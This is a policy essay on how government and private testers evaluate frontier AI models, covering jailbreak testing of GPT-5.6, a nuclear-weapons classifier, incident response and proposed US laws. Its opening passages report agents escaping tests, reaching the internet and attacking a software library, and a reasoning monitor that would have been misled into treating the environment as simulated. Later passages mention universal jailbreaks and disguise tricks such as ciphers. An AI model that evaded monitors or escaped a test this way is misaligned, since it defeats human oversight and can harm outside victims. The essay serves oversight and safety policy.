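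Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, then resumed them on 31 August with a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic also checked whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its three main incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This supports AISI's warning and is a good reason to monitor an agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

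There is no public sign that AISI or CAISI helped OpenAI or Anthropic respond to these incidents, though either institute may have helped in private. Anthropic asked METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and permission for staff to share confidential information. AISI would have been an awkward choice, since it was dealing with its own incident involving the same model. The institutes' public contributions came later and were more general, such as CAISI's October advice on controlling agents.

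### What testers and developers owe each other

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. It asks developers to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements.

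On the same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI and the NCSC would help develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. He also promised amendments to a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans put no obligation on AI developers, and that reporting might apply only to operators of essential services. This would be a serious gap, because victims may not know that an AI agent attacked them, while the developer or tester has the transcripts.

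For now, testers and developers have to agree between themselves on most of their duties. The most urgent duty is to notify anyone an agent may have harmed, even before the investigation is finished. They should also warn each other. Mythos 5's attack on the software library became public only after AISI had stopped its own test. If Anthropic already knew about the attack, an earlier private warning might have led AISI to restrict the agents' internet access.

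Warnings may also need to cover old tests. The security company Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. SC Media argues that testing contracts should address shared faults like this, so that a customer can learn whether one discovered months later affected its own tests.

That requires testers to log which model and settings they used, what access the agent had, who approved the test and everything the agent did. AISI asks developers not to log its tests, so it has to keep complete records itself and share the relevant ones after an incident. The records also have to be easy to search. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access.

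Someone must also have the authority and the means to stop a test at any hour. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop testing. It also recommends short-lived login details that staff can quickly revoke, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. A developer may also want the power to stop a government test of its model. This could prevent harm, but it would also let the developer end a test that was going badly for it, so the developer should have to record its reasons and share them with the tester.

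The evaluator and the developer should agree on the rules for restarting tests before anything goes wrong, when neither is under pressure to meet a launch date. AISI set a useful precedent by announcing its conditions for restarting and later reporting that it had met them. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners that want to run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A stronger rule would require whoever ran the failed test to recreate the failure in isolation, show the other side that the new controls stop it, and get an outside reviewer's agreement before resuming the most dangerous work.

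## What government testers add, and the case against relying on them

Developers can hire private testers and automate much of the search for jailbreaks, so government testers are worth having only if they add something beyond this. GPT-5.6 is the best public case for comparing the three, because OpenAI used them all before releasing the model in July 2026.

### Three kinds of testing on GPT-5.6

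Four private organisations attacked the model's safeguards for more than a month, using human experts as well as automated tools. OpenAI's own automated search combined several methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the attempts that succeed. The search took more than 700,000 GPU hours. A single chip would have needed about 80 years:

700,000 / (24 × 365) ≈ 80

| | Four private teams | Automated search | AISI |
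|---|---|---|---|
| Published effort | More than a month | More than 700,000 GPU hours | Several rounds, with jailbreaks often taking hours |
| Inside information | Monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | Not described | Monitor's reasoning, live labels and exact policy wording |
| Published findings | No number or description | Best attack succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
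| Position at launch | OpenAI had mitigated all findings | Best attack succeeded on none | OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected more |

AISI's results show that the private testing and the automated search had not made universal jailbreaks hard for a skilled team to find, although OpenAI had dealt with all the private teams' findings by launch.

AISI's results don't show that only a government could have found these jailbreaks. A fifth private team might have done just as well. The private teams may also have found some of the same jailbreaks, since OpenAI didn't publish the dates of AISI's rounds and some may have taken place before OpenAI had fixed the flaws the private teams reported. Having the exact policy wording may have helped AISI too, and OpenAI doesn't list that wording among the private teams' materials.

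The most useful missing figure is the overlap between the teams' findings. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second, and the same method works roughly for jailbreaks. Suppose that the private teams found 20 jailbreaks and AISI found 10. If eight of AISI's were already on the private teams' list, the estimated total is

20 × 10 / 8 = 25

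AISI would have added two weaknesses, and few would remain undiscovered. If only one was on the list, AISI would have added nine, but the estimate would rise to 200 and most of the weaknesses would remain undiscovered. The method assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, but every team finds the easy ones first, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. OpenAI could publish the overlap without describing any attack.

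Until it does, the GPT-5.6 results are a good reason to add another expert team, but a weaker reason to require that the team work for a government.

### Secret knowledge and the nuclear classifier

The case for government testers is stronger where the government knows things that private testers aren't allowed to know. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

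NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it, and Anthropic's staff turned it into a classifier.

Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, from examples that NNSA supplied. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

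In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed weapons queries, these figures also reveal what share of the prompts were dangerous:

0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

Only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, so the absence of false alarms is less impressive. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of those 80.

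Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter, because very few people who ask about nuclear physics want a bomb. Suppose 100 out of a million nuclear conversations are dangerous, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Anthropic then tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second Anthropic system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That was a fair test of whether it worked outside the laboratory, but Anthropic published no counts of correct or mistaken flags.

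The project shows that a government can give developers useful guidance based on secret knowledge without revealing the secrets themselves. Anthropic needed to know what to look for, but not every reason why NNSA considered it dangerous. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it.

But an attacker can still disguise what a developer knows to look for. Anthropic's account doesn't mention testing the classifier against ciphers, scattered fragments or the other tricks that AISI and CAISI used on the company's biological and chemical defences. A developer still needs jailbreakers to test those tricks, and that work doesn't require security clearances.

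The advantage is also smaller in other fields. Private organisations have a lot of expertise in biology and computer security, and much of the dangerous knowledge is already public. The NSA presumably knows things about hostile states' hacking methods that would help a developer build better cyber classifiers, but there is little public sign that it has shared them for this purpose.

### Who chooses the access and writes the account

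OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's results for GPT-5.6. But a developer could probably hide a bad result, because it controls the testers' access and often writes the only public account of the tests.

Private evaluators have the same problem. As late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. The two companies also choose their reviewers, which makes experts worry about the reviewers' independence.

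In May, METR (2026), the private group that AISI has asked to review its July incident, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research.

METR's October review concerned misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

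Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions. The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report.

Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. It can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. These terms are unusual. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

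METR's greater access gave it better evidence than in October, but readers could see less of that evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as METR acknowledged in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

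None of these reviews tested jailbreak defences, so they can't show whether METR would do AISI's job as well as AISI does. But they do show that a private reviewer can publicly criticise a developer, even one with the power to stop it. METR also tells readers what it could see, who could veto its work and whether the company removed anything important. AISI and CAISI could add the same details to their results without revealing secrets.

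### Testers who judge their own repairs

AISI and CAISI help to repair the defences that they later judge. A team that has spent months on a defence may want to believe that the work succeeded. It also needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics of private auditors have similar worries, comparing the conflicts of interest to those in accountancy, and that some conclude only state regulation is adequate.

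Governments have conflicts of interest too. AISI's parent department has signed an agreement with OpenAI on the economic opportunities of AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the company. In the United States, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* suggests this dispute was one likely reason for the order against Fable 5. If so, a company's relations with the government may affect how officials treat a reported jailbreak.

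AISI also has a conflict of interest over its own July incident. It asked METR to judge its conduct, and Tom's Hardware reports that AISI is one of METR's funders. METR takes no money from AI companies.

There is no clear sign that helping OpenAI has made AISI lenient. After more than a year of joint work, AISI was still breaking the company's defences and predicting that it would do so again. The risk of leniency is greater when the verdict is favourable, as it was for OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, because readers have no figures to check it against. One remedy would be for CAISI to carry out the final retest when AISI has advised on a repair, and vice versa.

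### Voluntary tests and the dispute over stronger powers

Because the testing is voluntary, a developer can release a model while testers are still getting past its safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Fable 5. A simple ban on releasing models with known types of weakness wouldn't work, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Someone therefore has to decide how much weakness is acceptable, and in the United States the companies and the government spent much of 2026 arguing about who that should be.

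In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials considered the model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

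*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations took part in the preview. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the government their names and received feedback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that the arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including those defending computer systems. Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

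OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials but didn't say what they were, according to Fortune (2026). Government pressure may therefore have improved the safeguards, but outsiders can't check this or tell which agency's tests mattered.

Two months later, by contrast, government officials reviewed GPT-6 Astra and asked for no changes, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He meant this as reassurance, but The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) pointed out that the government had no power to approve or reject the model. Astra's safeguards may have satisfied the reviewers, or the reviewers may have measured the model's abilities and done little to attack its defences. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported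 that the White House doesn't plan to publish its framework, so Brockman's statement is very weak evidence about the safeguards.

Cooperating with the government didn't protect Anthropic when officials suddenly changed their minds about Fable 5. The company had reportedly worked with the government to look for flaws in the model, and officials raised no objection when it announced the release. The Commerce Department then forced Fable offline with an export-control order. Brad Carson, head of the AI safety organisation Public First, accepted that the government should be able to recall dangerous models but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless" (Nairametrics' *White House asks OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 access* (2026)).

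The government thus had considerable power over releases in the summer of 2026 but had published no standard for using it. Several proposals would change this.

OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models and wants Congress to strengthen CAISI for the job. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states lack the experts and access to classified systems that this work requires. He also called for independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI would benefit from having one set of rules instead of many, and critics say that some regulation would favour the leading companies over smaller competitors. But Lehane is right that a federal body is better placed than 50 states to test for national security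 risks.

Anthropic's draft bill would rely more on private evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This requirement would prevent a repeat of the Fable order, but it would also make it very hard to block a model because of a jailbreak, since it is much easier for testers to show that a defence fails than to show what an attacker will do next.

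The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would go furthest towards making repairs compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the reviews would focus on dangerous capabilities, and it isn't clear how much the NSA would attack the safeguards.

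Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It doesn't cover incidents during structured tests, so it probably wouldn't have applied to some of the July incidents (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is still unclear what any AI law would look like (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

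The best argument for keeping the tests voluntary is that developers share more with testers who can't punish them. AISI needs to see classifier results, policy texts and prototypes, and a company might share only what the law requires if a bad result could block its launch. The argument is weaker when a company shares everything and then releases the model anyway. Voluntary testing also depends on companies continuing to cooperate, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access.

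A law could compel access and retesting without requiring the government to approve each release. The European Commission has had a power of this kind since August 2026. It can demand access to a model already on the market if the developer's documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. A similar power before release would suit safeguards better, because repairs are easier then. Such a law could also require the developer to publish the date of the last retest and whether any serious jailbreak still worked.

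### Limited staff, absent companies and open models

CAISI may be too small for the role OpenAI wants it to play. Its 2026 budget is about $10 million, while METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR may spend that money over several years, but the US government is not outspending private evaluators.

A small team can still find serious flaws, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent showed, and it can borrow experts from other agencies, as the nuclear classifier project did from NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. But every new model and every repair needs another round of attacks, and borrowed experts have other jobs. If CAISI has to choose, it should probably leave routine jailbreak testing to private teams and concentrate on classified risks and retesting the most important repairs.

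Companies that don't work with the institutes gain much less. They can use CAISI's public agent tests, read the study of poisoned training data and follow the published guidance, but the detailed jailbreak reports go to the company whose model AISI or CAISI attacked. Signing an agreement isn't enough either. xAI had signed one with CAISI about two months before FAR.AI cheaply broke Grok 4.5's safeguards. A developer still has to spend money on its defences, and the institutes can't force it to.

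Attackers can switch to a poorly defended model or an open one. Chinese open models are increasingly capable, so strong safeguards on American products won't keep dangerous abilities from attackers forever.

Safeguards can still delay attackers, since a weaker open model may not be able to do the hardest parts of the work. If open models take six months to match the best closed ones, good safeguards give defenders a head start of up to six months. OpenAI makes a similar case for GPT-5.6, which it found better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as models improve. The delay is most valuable in computer security, where a company can patch a flaw in days. It helps less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better detection take much longer to develop.
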